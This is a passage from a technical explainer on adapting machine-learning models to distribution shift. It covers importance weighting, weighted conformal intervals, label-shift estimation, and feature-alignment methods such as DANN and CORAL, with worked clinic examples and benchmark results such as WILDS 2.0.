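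On photos of office objects from four sources, the method also beat ordinary training when both networks started from scratch. Starting from pretrained features raised the accuracy of both, but ordinary training gained more and then beat the method on three of the four targets (96% against 86%, 88% against 77%, and 100% against 83%). These tests compared whole training procedures, so the compression rather than the weights may explain the gap. Compression can discard information that matters in the target setting, and the covariate shift assumption may then fail for the compressed features even if it holds for the original inputs.

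### When weighting changes little

If the clinic's model stores a separate risk for each reading, weighting the data by reading leaves the risk after a high reading at 50%, as in the retraining example. Under covariate shift that risk is correct, so the old model needed no adaptation.

Weights matter when the model is too simple to be right for every input. A model that gives every patient the same risk would predict 20% if fitted to the source data and 28% if fitted to the weighted data, and 28% is the better estimate for the clinic. A straight line fitted to a curved relation has to be wrong somewhere, and weighting moves the errors to inputs that are rare in the target setting.

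*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) makes the same distinction for regression, where a model class that contains the true relation reaches the best target model without weights, given enough data. But Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, show that even a very flexible kind of model needs weights if it cannot represent the true relation.

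### Deep networks that fit all their training data

Weighting makes a model favour accuracy on some training cases over others, but deep networks can often fit every case, so they don't have to make that trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 photos of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared. Networks with different weights then agreed on test images about as much as networks that differed only in their random starting values.

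Giving a case a weight of 3 is like including it three times. Once a linear classifier separates the two classes, long training with the usual cross-entropy loss moves the boundary towards the position with the widest gap between them. That position depends only on where the nearest cases are, so copying cases doesn't change it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal explanation that also covers deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

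In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, importance weights kept some of their effect when the network was trained with a penalty on large parameters or with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not preserve the effect. Removing cases from one class changed the predictions even though down-weighting that class didn't, so a team with plenty of data could remove cases instead of reweighting them.

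Later work found ways to make weighting effective. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights affect the decision boundary even after the model fits every case. Using such a loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

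Stopping training early is a simpler way to keep the weights effective. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early (2026)* explains that training approaches the weight-independent boundary extremely slowly, so the weights still matter when most people stop. This fits Byrd and Lipton's results, in which the language model BERT took over 100 passes to settle when the weights were extreme. People usually fine-tune it for three or four. The drawback is that the stopping point then determines how strongly the weights act. Another option is to retrain only the last layer, since weights have more influence on small models. *Thumb on the Scale (2025)* studies how to choose the weights in that case.

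### Weighted prediction intervals

Weights can also correct a model's stated uncertainty without changing its predictions. *Conformal prediction* builds intervals from a model's past errors. To get 90% intervals, a team runs the model on labelled cases it was not trained on, finds the margin that about 90% of its errors fall within, and extends each new prediction by that margin in both directions.

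Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. It is wrong by more than three days for 25% of patients with high readings and 3% of those with low readings. In the source data, where 32% of patients have high readings, a margin of three days covers 90% of patients. At the clinic, where 50% have high readings, it covers only 86%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct this by giving the error on source case i a share of

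w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x))

where x is the new input and the sum runs over the labelled cases. The new case receives the remaining share, w(x) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)). Because its error is unknown, the method treats it as infinite. The margin is the smallest value for which the errors up to that size have a total share of at least 90%.

Under covariate shift, if the supports overlap and the true weights are used, the interval contains the outcome with at least 90% probability. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model gives wide intervals. The 90% is an average over patients, so coverage can be lower for a particular group.

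The interval becomes infinitely wide for patients very unlike the source data. If the weights of 100 labelled cases sum to 100 and a new patient has a weight of 25, the patient's share of the total weight is 25/125 = 20%. The known errors then have a combined share of only 80%, so no finite margin reaches 90%. This is sensible because the source data contain little information about such a patient.

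Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with an artificial covariate shift and a goal of 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of outcomes on average. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by either of two classifiers. Coverage varied more from split to split than without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference. One classifier, a random forest, assigned a probability of 1 that an input came from the target in about 2% of cases, which gives an infinite weight. The researchers therefore limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

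This dataset had only five features, and estimating weights is much harder with hundreds. The guarantee also assumes that the target distribution does not depend on the training data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution (2024)* discusses cases that break this assumption, such as when a model trained on the data influences which inputs come next.

### Weights for label shift

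Under label shift, P(x|y) stays the same, and the derivation used for covariate shift gives weights that depend only on the outcome:

w(y) = P_target(y) / P_source(y)

Nobody has seen the target outcomes, so the team has to infer the numerator. *Black-box shift estimation*, the method of Lipton and colleagues, does this from the model's predictions. Under label shift, the model classifies ill patients as ill just as often as before, and likewise for healthy patients. For each predicted class i,

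target share predicted as i = Σ_j P_source(predicted i, true j) × w(j)

The probabilities P_source(predicted i, true j) form the *confusion matrix*, which the team can measure on source cases held back from training. The target shares on the left come from running the model on unlabelled target inputs. With k classes, this gives k equations for k unknown weights.

At the clinic, the model calls a patient ill when the reading is high, so the equations are

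0.16 × w(ill) + 0.16 × w(healthy) = 0.50

0.04 × w(ill) + 0.64 × w(healthy) = 0.50

The solution is w(ill) = 2.5 and w(healthy) = 0.625. Since 20% of source patients were ill, the estimated illness rate at the clinic is 2.5 × 20% = 50%.

The model's confusion matrix must be invertible, which rules out a model that gives everyone the same prediction, but the model does not have to be accurate or give reliable probabilities. Every outcome in the target setting must also occur in the source data, because reweighting cannot make up for a disease with no cases in the source hospital's data.

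The next table shows how differently the two kinds of weight treat 1,000 source patients.

| | Unweighted | Weighted by reading | Weighted by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, high reading | 160 | 250 | 400 |
| Healthy, high reading | 160 | 250 | 100 |
| Ill, low reading | 40 | 29 | 100 |
| Healthy, low reading | 640 | 471 | 400 |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 870 | 640 |

Both weighted datasets contain 500 high readings, as the clinic's data do.

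### Correcting predictions without retraining

A team that knows the outcome weights can correct the model's probabilities directly. Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, give the rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

P_target(y|x) = w(y) P_source(y|x) / Σ_j w(j) P_source(j|x)

For a patient with a high reading, the old model gives each outcome a 50% probability. Multiplying these by the weights gives 1.25 for ill and 0.3125 for healthy, so the corrected risk is 1.25/1.5625 = 80%. The same calculation for a low reading raises the risk from 6% to 20%. A hospital that bought its model can do this without the source data if the vendor supplies the confusion matrix and the share of each outcome in it.

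Saerens and colleagues (2002) proposed an alternative that does not need a confusion matrix. It uses *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. Correct every target patient's probability using the current estimate of the illness rate.
2. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate of the illness rate.

The estimates of the clinic's illness rate start from the source rate of 20%, rise to 28%, 35%, 40% and 43%, and eventually settle at 50%. The 28% estimate is the average of the uncorrected predictions, so it is the illness rate under covariate shift.

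EM needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% should be ill. Suppose the model gives risks of 40% and 10% instead of the correct 50% and 6%. EM then estimates an illness rate of 60%. Black-box shift estimation still gives the correct rate of 50% if the model classifies the same patients as ill, because it doesn't use the probabilities. The correction rule does use them, so even with the right weights it gives a risk of 73% for a high reading instead of 80%.

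Modern neural networks are often badly calibrated. Tian and colleagues cite experiments by Alexandari and colleagues (2020) in which EM performed poorly with an ordinary neural network but beat the confusion-matrix methods once the network's probabilities were recalibrated on labelled source data. The result also depends on the choice of recalibration method. ELSA doesn't need recalibration and achieved competitive accuracy by solving a set of linear equations. More recently, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presented a method that consistently beat EM on two standard image datasets under several kinds of calibration.

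### Small samples and weak models

Solving the equations of black-box shift estimation can greatly amplify noise. At the clinic, the estimated illness rate is (share of high readings − 0.2) / 0.6. With 100 readings, the share has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.6 raises this to about 8 points for the estimated illness rate. If the test read high for 55% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error would be 50 points.

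Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, reduce this noise in two ways. They add a penalty that favours weights near 1 when solving the equations, and then apply only part of the estimated shift:

weight used = 1 + λ × (estimated weight − 1)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the joint error. With λ = ½, the clinic's weights would be 1.75 and 0.81, which correspond to an illness rate of 35%. In image experiments with few target inputs, partial weights improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full weights and no weights.

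A team can also report how uncertain its weights are. *From matrix inversion to constraints (2026)* gives confidence regions for them that are valid at any sample size. If the region for the clinic includes illness rates of both 20% and 70%, the estimate of 50% is a poor basis for changing treatment.

### Outcome rates that keep changing

The share of patients with flu changes through the year, so a single correction goes out of date. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows how to update the weights after every prediction without seeing any outcomes.

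Each new input gives a very rough estimate of the current outcome rates. With the formula above, one high reading gives an illness rate of (1 − 0.2)/0.6 = 133%, and one low reading gives −33%. Neither is a possible rate, but the estimates average to 50% when half the readings are high. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of using these estimates. The first averages all the estimates so far, and the second averages only those in a recent window. The third, online gradient descent, takes a small step after each input in the direction that should reduce the error.

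The methods were tested on computer science papers from arXiv, using each paper's abstract to predict which of 23 categories it belonged to. The popularity of these categories changed between 1991 and 2020. The model was trained on the oldest half of the papers and tested on the newest quarter, which contained 58,437 papers.

| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% |
| Average of all estimates so far | 25.6% |
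| Window of 100 papers | 30.1% |
| Window of 1,000 papers | 26.1% |
| Window of 10,000 papers | 25.9% |
| Online gradient descent | 25.5% |
| Best fixed correction, chosen using the true categories | 25.6% |

A window of 100 papers made predictions worse overall, probably because it is far too small to estimate the shares of 23 categories. The best method cut the error rate by 1.7 percentage points, hardly more than a single fixed correction would have. Following changes within the test period therefore added little to the benefit of correcting the overall difference between old and new papers.

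Following changes in the mix was more useful in simulations on photos, where the mix alternated between many dogs and many cats. With a period of 10,000 images, a window of 1,000 reduced the error rate from 11.6% to 7.8%. But with a period of 100, a window of 100 lagged behind each change, which raised the error rate to 12.2%. Wu and colleagues recommend gradient descent, which was the most reliable method overall.

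### Averages and continuous outcomes

Sometimes the goal is an average for the target population, such as the clinic's illness rate or mean length of stay. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates this by averaging the model's predictions on unlabelled cases, then adding the model's average error on labelled ones. In its basic form, it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. At the clinic, the predictions average 28% and the average error on labelled source cases is zero, so the estimate is 28%, even if label shift has raised the true rate to 50%.

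In *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) developed an estimator for such quantities under label shift. It also works for continuous outcomes, which require estimating a curve of weights instead of one number per class. Their method uses a guess at this curve to obtain an estimate that approaches the truth as the data grow, then computes the final answer from that estimate. They proved that, for large samples, no other estimator in a broad standard class has a smaller variance. *Learning under Target Shift (2026)* uses the same kind of continuous weights to train regression models.

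These results get the most from the available data when label shift holds. They offer no protection when P(x|y) has changed.

### When the assumption is wrong

If the clinic weights by reading but the change is label shift, the model still gives a 50% risk after a high reading, although the actual risk is 80%. The weighted error estimate for the rule "ill if high" is 28%, but the actual error is 20%.

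The opposite mistake does more damage here and is a case of negative transfer. If the clinic corrects for label shift but the true change is covariate shift, it raises the predicted risk from a correct 50% to 80% after a high reading, and from a correct 6% to 20% after a low one. The correction also causes negative transfer in the earlier example of concept drift, where the true risk after a high reading is 32%, so the prediction moves in the wrong direction.

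Changes in measurement cause similar problems in real data. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer (2026)* tested how well black-box shift estimation, its regularised version and EM estimate the mix of classes in a target dataset. On single-cell data where the measurement process had changed, these estimates gave only 5% to 18% of the improvement that the true mix gave. On photos of household and office objects, they gave 29% to 43%. A method based on nearest neighbours achieved 69% on the cell data, and one based on optimal transport achieved 59% on the photos, but no method was best on both.

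Unlabelled data allow some checks on whether label shift holds. A negative weight may mean that it doesn't, although noise can also cause one. At the clinic, a weight is negative whenever the share of high readings falls outside the 20% to 80% range that label shift allows.

Readings with more levels allow a stricter check. Suppose the test reads high, medium or low for 60%, 20% and 20% of the ill, and for 10%, 10% and 80% of the healthy. If 35% of the clinic's readings are high, label shift implies that half the patients are ill and 15% of readings are medium. If 30% are medium, label shift is false. A share of 15% would support label shift but not prove it, since other changes can produce the same readings.

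Covariate shift requires support overlap but otherwise does not restrict the target inputs. A team can test the weights by checking that the weighted source data resemble the target data, but testing whether P(y|x) has stayed the same requires some true outcomes, such as the 20 follow-ups described earlier.

### Combined shifts

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* studies a model that covers both kinds of shift at once. The weight for each case is the product of one factor for its input and another for its outcome:

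w(x, y) = u(x) × v(y)

Covariate shift is the special case where v is constant, and label shift is the case where u is constant. The model is more realistic than either, but it has more unknowns. At the clinic, suppose v is twice as large for ill patients as for healthy ones. The risk is then 67% after a high reading and 11% after a low one, and 39% of patients are ill. With a suitable u, half the readings are high, so this combination fits the clinic's data exactly as well as the two pure shifts do. Other values of v give different risks and a different share of ill patients.

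One extra fact can settle the question. If the clinic learns from a random sample of patients that 39% are ill, v must be twice as large for ill patients as for healthy ones, and the team can correct both risks. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* also extends the EM method to this model, but no algorithm can recover the proportion of ill patients from the readings alone.

*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids assuming a particular type of shift by using some information about target outcomes, without needing individual labels. The method can use two groups of unlabelled target cases if the share of positive outcomes in each group is known and the groups differ only in that share.

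A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the clinic has two wards, and knows from past audits that 60% of patients in the first and 10% in the second are ill. High readings make up 65% of the total in the first ward and 46.25% in the second. If a is the share of ill patients with high readings and b is the share of healthy ones, then

0.6a + 0.4b = 0.65

0.1a + 0.9b = 0.4625

The solution is a = 80% and b = 42.5%. The test still catches the same share of ill patients as before, but it now reads high for over twice the share of healthy ones, which is the concept drift from the earlier example. The clinic has found this drift without learning whether any individual patient is ill. The calculation fails if the audits are out of date, or if the test behaves differently in the two wards.

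## Learning features that look the same in both settings

Reweighting can't help when the source data contain nothing like the target inputs. If one hospital's stain turns tissue slides pink and another's turns them purple, no weighting of the pink slides produces a purple one. A pathologist can still read both, because the cells have the same shapes. *Feature alignment* similarly trains the early layers of a neural network to produce features that predict the source labels but don't reveal which setting an input came from.

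The idea comes from the bound on target error, source error + ½ d + λ. If the team measures the divergence d on the features instead of the raw inputs, training can reduce it by making source and target features harder to tell apart. Training can reduce the source error at the same time, but it may also raise the joint error λ without anyone noticing. The approach still became very popular, and *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) found that most of the recent methods for deep networks aligned features in some form.

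### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) described in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into features, a label predictor turns the features into a prediction, and a domain classifier estimates from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target. Each training step works like this:

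1. Take some labelled source cases and some unlabelled target inputs.
2. Compute the features of all of them.
3. Adjust the label predictor to reduce its loss on the source cases.
4. Adjust the domain classifier to reduce its loss on both groups.
5. Adjust the feature extractor to reduce the label loss and *increase* the domain loss.

The quantity behind these steps is

E = label loss on source cases − α × (domain loss on source cases + domain loss on target cases)

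where each loss is an average and α sets how much alignment counts. The feature extractor and label predictor minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it. The domain loss for one input is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct setting. It is 0.11 when p is 90% and 0.69 when p is 50%, which is guessing.

Standard software adjusts every part of a network to reduce a single loss, so the fifth step needs a workaround. Ganin and colleagues put a *gradient reversal layer* between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal by −1 on the way back. Suppose that raising one weight in the feature extractor brings more stain colour into the features, which reduces the label loss at a rate of 0.3 and the domain loss at 0.5. Without the reversal, training would raise the weight. With the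 reversal and α = 1, raising the weight changes E at a rate of −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so training lowers the weight. With α = 0.1, the rate is −0.25, so training raises the weight and the colour stays in the features.

The team discards the domain classifier after training. The link to the bound holds only if the domain classifier is at least as flexible as the label predictor. Otherwise, the label predictor could respond to differences that the domain classifier cannot detect.

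Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on 300 source points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and 300 target points in the same pattern rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some target points, while DANN classified every source and target point correctly. The gains were larger on handwritten digits. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, cite earlier work in which the source images were plain digits and the target images were digits laid over colour photographs. Accuracy was above 55% with source-only training, above 80% with unlabelled target images, and above 95% with target labels. Importance weighting could not have produced the gain from unlabelled images, because the source contained no colour images.

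### Matching summary statistics

Adversarial training can be unstable, since two parts of the network pull in opposite directions. A simpler approach computes some statistics of the source and target features and penalises the difference. *Correlation alignment* (CORAL) uses the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, add this penalty to the label loss:

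CORAL loss = (1 / 4d²) × sum of squared differences between the two covariance matrices

where d is now the number of features. With one feature that has a variance of 4 in the source and 1 in the target, the loss is ¼ × (4 − 1)² = 2.25. An earlier, linear version of the method transforms the source features before training a classifier on them. In this example it would halve their spread. Later implementations often add the squared difference in means.

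The CORAL loss is useless alone, because a network can bring it to zero by giving every input the same features. Sun and Saenko therefore choose its weight so that it and the label loss are about equal at the end of training, a rule that needs no target labels. On photos of 31 kinds of office object from three sources, their method averaged 72.1% accuracy over the six source-target pairs, compared with 70.1% without adaptation. The largest gain was 4.8 points, with shop photos as the source and webcam photos as the target.

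*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (CORAL, 2016) acknowledges that covariances miss finer structure. For example, a source feature might be −1 or +1 equally often, while the target feature is 0 in 75% of cases and −2 or +2 in 12.5% each. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so CORAL does not detect the difference.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect this difference. Like kernel mean matching, it compares the averages of many functions at once, but training changes the features instead of the weights. It needs only a similarity k between pairs of cases, usually exp(−distance² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for distant ones:

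MMD² = average k within the source + average k within the target − 2 × average k between them

With σ = 1, the discrepancy in the example is 0.57 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.15, while two identical distributions would give 0. If σ is far larger than the distances in the data, every similarity is close to 1 and the discrepancy is close to 0.

### Moving one sample onto the other

*Optimal transport* maps the source cases onto the target cases with as little total movement as possible. The moved cases keep their labels, so the team can train a model on them. *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation* (2015) is an early paper on the approach.

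In a small example, three source patients have blood values of 1, 2 and 3, and only the third is ill. Three new patients have values of 3, 4 and 5. The plan that moves the source values onto the new ones with the smallest total squared distance adds 2 to every value, for a total of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Leaving the 3 in place and moving the others to 4 and 5 would give a total of at least 18. After the move, the ill source patient has a value of 5, and the one with a value of 3 is healthy.

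That is correct if the clinic's new analyser adds 2 to every reading. If the analyser is unchanged and the new patients really have higher values, the patient at 3 is ill, like the source patient with that value. The unlabelled values are the same in both cases. In the music-streaming experiment by Leest and colleagues, the transport estimate was likewise good after a database fault but very poor after a real change in behaviour.

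*Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation* (Courty, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) transports inputs and outcomes together. Because the target outcomes are missing, the method uses the model's own predictions in their place, and it improves the transport plan and the model at the same time. It assumes that a transformation connects the two joint distributions and that optimal transport can find it, which is again an assumption about why the data changed.

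### Perfect alignment with every prediction wrong

All these methods reduce the first two terms of the bound but do not control λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of how badly they can fail as a result.

A hypothetical disease affects people with mid-range values of a blood marker. Source patients have values spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 are ill. Target patients have values spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those *below* 1.5 are ill. The rule "ill between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies everyone correctly, so λ is 0.

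Now suppose a feature extractor adds 1 to the negative values and subtracts 1 from the positive ones. Both groups are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, and no classifier can tell them apart. But ill patients are above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target. Any prediction at a given feature value is right in one setting and wrong in the other, so a model's two error rates add up to 100%. A model that is perfect on the source data is wrong about every target patient. Alignment has reduced the divergence to zero and raised λ from 0 to 100%.

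A better feature extractor replaces each target value x with 2 − x. The target patients again fill the range from 0 to 1, but the ill ones are now above 0.5, as in the source. Both extractors give zero source error and zero divergence, so they score equally on the training objective, even though this one classifies every target patient correctly and the other misclassifies them all. Complete reversals are probably rare in practice because networks start from similar features for similar inputs, but the objective does not prevent them.

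### When the outcome becomes more common

Matching features can also fail in a more ordinary case, when the proportion of ill patients changes. Suppose 20% of patients in the source data are ill but 50% are ill at the clinic, the features have the same distribution in both settings, and the model is right about every source patient. The model then classifies 20% of patients as ill in the source data, and therefore 20% at the clinic too. Since half of the clinic's patients are ill, at least 30% of the model's predictions there are wrong.

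A model that is less accurate on source patients may do better at the clinic, but only slightly. If it is wrong about 5% of source patients, it labels at most 25% of them ill, and therefore at most 25% of the clinic's patients. Its error at the clinic is then at least 25%. In general, when features match perfectly, the source and target errors add up to at least the change in the illness rate.

Under pure label shift, a model trained only on source data avoids this damage. If it is perfect on every kind of source patient, it stays perfect at the clinic, while alignment raises the error from 0% to at least 30%. The distribution of features should differ between the two settings because the mix of patients differs.

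Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (D_labels − D_features)²

Each D is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The bound applies whenever D_labels is at least as large as D_features. For illness rates of 20% and 50%, D_labels is 0.27, so with perfectly matched features the errors add up to at least 3.7%. This is much weaker than the 30% from direct counting, and Zhao and colleagues note that the bound isn't tight. In their own example, which is similar to the blood-marker one, the bound is 0%, although the errors add up to 100%. The bound is useful because it shows that the conflict applies to any alignment method, including those with separate feature extractors for the two settings.

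They also trained DANN on three collections of digit images with different proportions of each digit. In all four source-target pairs shown, target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. A team without target labels could measure only source accuracy, so it would miss the decline.

### Lost information and missing overlap

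Alignment removes information that distinguishes the settings, some of which may be needed for the prediction. Suppose that among patients with a given reading, 10% of the young and 50% of the old are ill in both settings. Old patients make up half of this group in the source data and 80% at the clinic. Age helps predict which setting a patient came from, so strong alignment discourages the network from using it. Without age, the model learns an average risk of 30% from the source data, while the true average at the clinic is 42%. The same features then go with different risks in the two settings, so the covariate shift assumption fails for them, as it can after compression. With age, the model would have predicted the right risk for both the young and the old.

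Johansson and colleagues describe a case where the data cannot determine which feature to discard. In the source, every patient has a high value of one marker, A or B, and a low value of the other. In the target, both markers are high or both are low. Illness depends only on B. Each marker alone has the same distribution in both settings and predicts the source labels perfectly. A model that keeps only B is right about every target patient, while one that keeps only A is wrong about all of them. No combination of marker values occurs in both settings, so assuming covariate shift does not determine which marker matters.

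Alignment can also be unnecessarily strict. If the source data already cover every kind of target patient, a flexible model may need no adaptation, even if the proportions of each kind differ greatly between source and target. In one example, MMD is larger for a target that the source covers completely than for a target partly outside it, so MMD is a poor guide to where adaptation is needed.

To test this, they trained DANN with plain digits as the source and removed more and more digit classes from the target. DANN became steadily less accurate, even though the source contained every class left in the target. When the target digits were overlaid on photographs, DANN beat source-only training while few classes were missing, but eventually did no better. Refitting only the label predictor with true target labels restored almost all of the accuracy. The features therefore still contained the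 necessary information, but alignment had given some target digits features that the source-trained label predictor assigned to other digits.

Johansson and colleagues suggest penalising only the regions where target cases are common and source cases are rare. They also suggest training the network to reconstruct its inputs from its features, so that it discards less information. With either change, the remaining error from lost information still cannot be measured without target labels.

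### Combining alignment with class weights

The problem with changed outcome rates has a more direct repair. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, assume that some features look the same for ill patients in both settings, and the same for healthy ones. The raw inputs may differ, as pink and purple slides do. Their method repeats three steps during training:

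1. Estimate how much more or less common each class is in the target, using the confusion matrix as in black-box shift estimation.
2. Weight the source cases accordingly.
3. Align the target features with the *weighted* source features.

For the clinic, the correct weights are 2.5 for ill patients and 0.625 for healthy ones, so ill patients make up half of the weighted source data. The model can then align the features perfectly and predict that half of the clinic's patients are ill. If the features also match within each class, the source and target error rates add up to at most twice the source error rate of the worst-predicted class. If that class has an error rate of 5%, the sum is at most 10%.

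On 100 digit tasks with different class proportions, the weighted version of DANN beat the ordinary one every time, by 6.6 points on average. On standard image datasets, whose classes are fairly balanced, it gained between 1.2 and 2.7 points. The gains were larger when the researchers removed 70% of the source images from half of the classes:

| Altered dataset | Source-only | DANN | Estimated weights | True weights |
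|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Synthetic to real images | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Household and office objects | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

These figures are optimistic because each is the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, and identifying that point requires target labels. The researchers reported the best accuracy partly to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declined as training went on.

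Weighting doesn't remove the risk of matching the wrong classes. In the blood-marker example, half of the patients in each setting are ill, so every weight is 1 and weighting changes nothing. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted alignment matches each class correctly if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both settings. Checking that the regions are the same requires target labels.

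### A test on realistic shifts

Most early experiments adapted models between photos and sketches, or between collections of digits. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested adaptation on shifts that occur in practice. Their benchmark, WILDS 2.0, has eight datasets for problems such as finding tumours in slides from a new hospital and classifying land use in later satellite images. It adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to the labelled data.

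The researchers tuned every method separately on each dataset, in more than 600 experiments. They chose the settings and the stopping point using labelled data from a third distribution, different from both the training data and the target. For the tumour problem, this data came from another hospital. The procedure doesn't use target labels, but it requires labels from a third distribution, which many teams lack.

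Besides CORAL and DANN, they tested three methods that train on the model's own predictions (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student) and two kinds of pretraining on unlabelled data. For images they used SwAV, which trains a network to assign altered copies of an image to the same cluster. For text they continued BERT's pretraining. They then fine-tuned the pretrained models on the labelled source data.

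| Target problem and measure | Source-only | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital (accuracy, %) | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use, later years (accuracy in worst region, %) | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Animals, new cameras (F1, %) | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
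| Wealth, new countries (correlation) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Wheat heads, new fields (accuracy, %) | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
| Molecules, new structures (average precision, %) | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments (accuracy in worst group, %) | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
| Product reviews, new users (accuracy at 10th percentile, %) | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |

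CORAL and DANN did not beat source-only training on any of the six datasets where the researchers tried them. On the tumour dataset, Camelyon17, DANN was 13.6 points worse. Results there varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 7.4 points for source-only training and 9.2 for DANN, so CORAL's 4-point deficit may be partly due to chance. Noisy Student and SwAV were both more accurate and more consistent.

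The source-only image models already used *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. On Camelyon17, this alone raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. The alterations included colour changes that imitate the differences between hospitals' stains. Using this rough knowledge of how hospitals differ improved accuracy more than any attempt to align their features.

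Faulty code probably doesn't explain the poor results, because the same implementations of every method except CORAL beat source-only training on a standard test that moves from photos to sketches. Success on that test evidently does little to predict success on a new hospital or a new country. For the animals and the toxic comments, the unlabelled data came from sources other than the target, which may also have limited the benefit.

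Continued pretraining on text did not help either. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that BERT's original training text already resembled online comments and reviews. Earlier studies had found gains on biomedical and computer-science text, which is less like BERT's training text. The evaluations on the two text datasets also measure accuracy for particular groups of people, and the unlabelled text gives no direct information about errors in those groups.

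Models trained with the true labels of the "unlabelled" images did much better than the best adapted models. On the land-use dataset, FMoW, the model trained with labels reached 58.7%, compared with 37.8% for the best adapted model. On the animal photos, the figures were 44.0% and 32.1%. The researchers also warned that newer alignment methods might do better than CORAL and DANN. WILDS 2.0 is therefore evidence about these two methods and the networks of 2021, and stronger pretrained models could now give different results.

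### Alignment on top of a pretrained model

Many teams now leave a large pretrained model unchanged and train only a small network on its features. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) tested alignment with this setup in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* They trained the small network to recognise positive and negative opinions in shop and restaurant reviews, then applied it to movie reviews and financial news. The features came from FinBERT, a small model pretrained on financial text, and from three sizes of the general model Qwen3-Embedding (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters).

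For movie reviews, alignment made almost no difference. Without it, F1 scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. Adding DANN, MMD or both changed them by −0.020 to +0.003. The two kinds of review are written in similar language, and the pretrained features apparently covered both.

The scores for financial news varied far more:

| Financial news (F1) | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
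| No alignment | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| DANN | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
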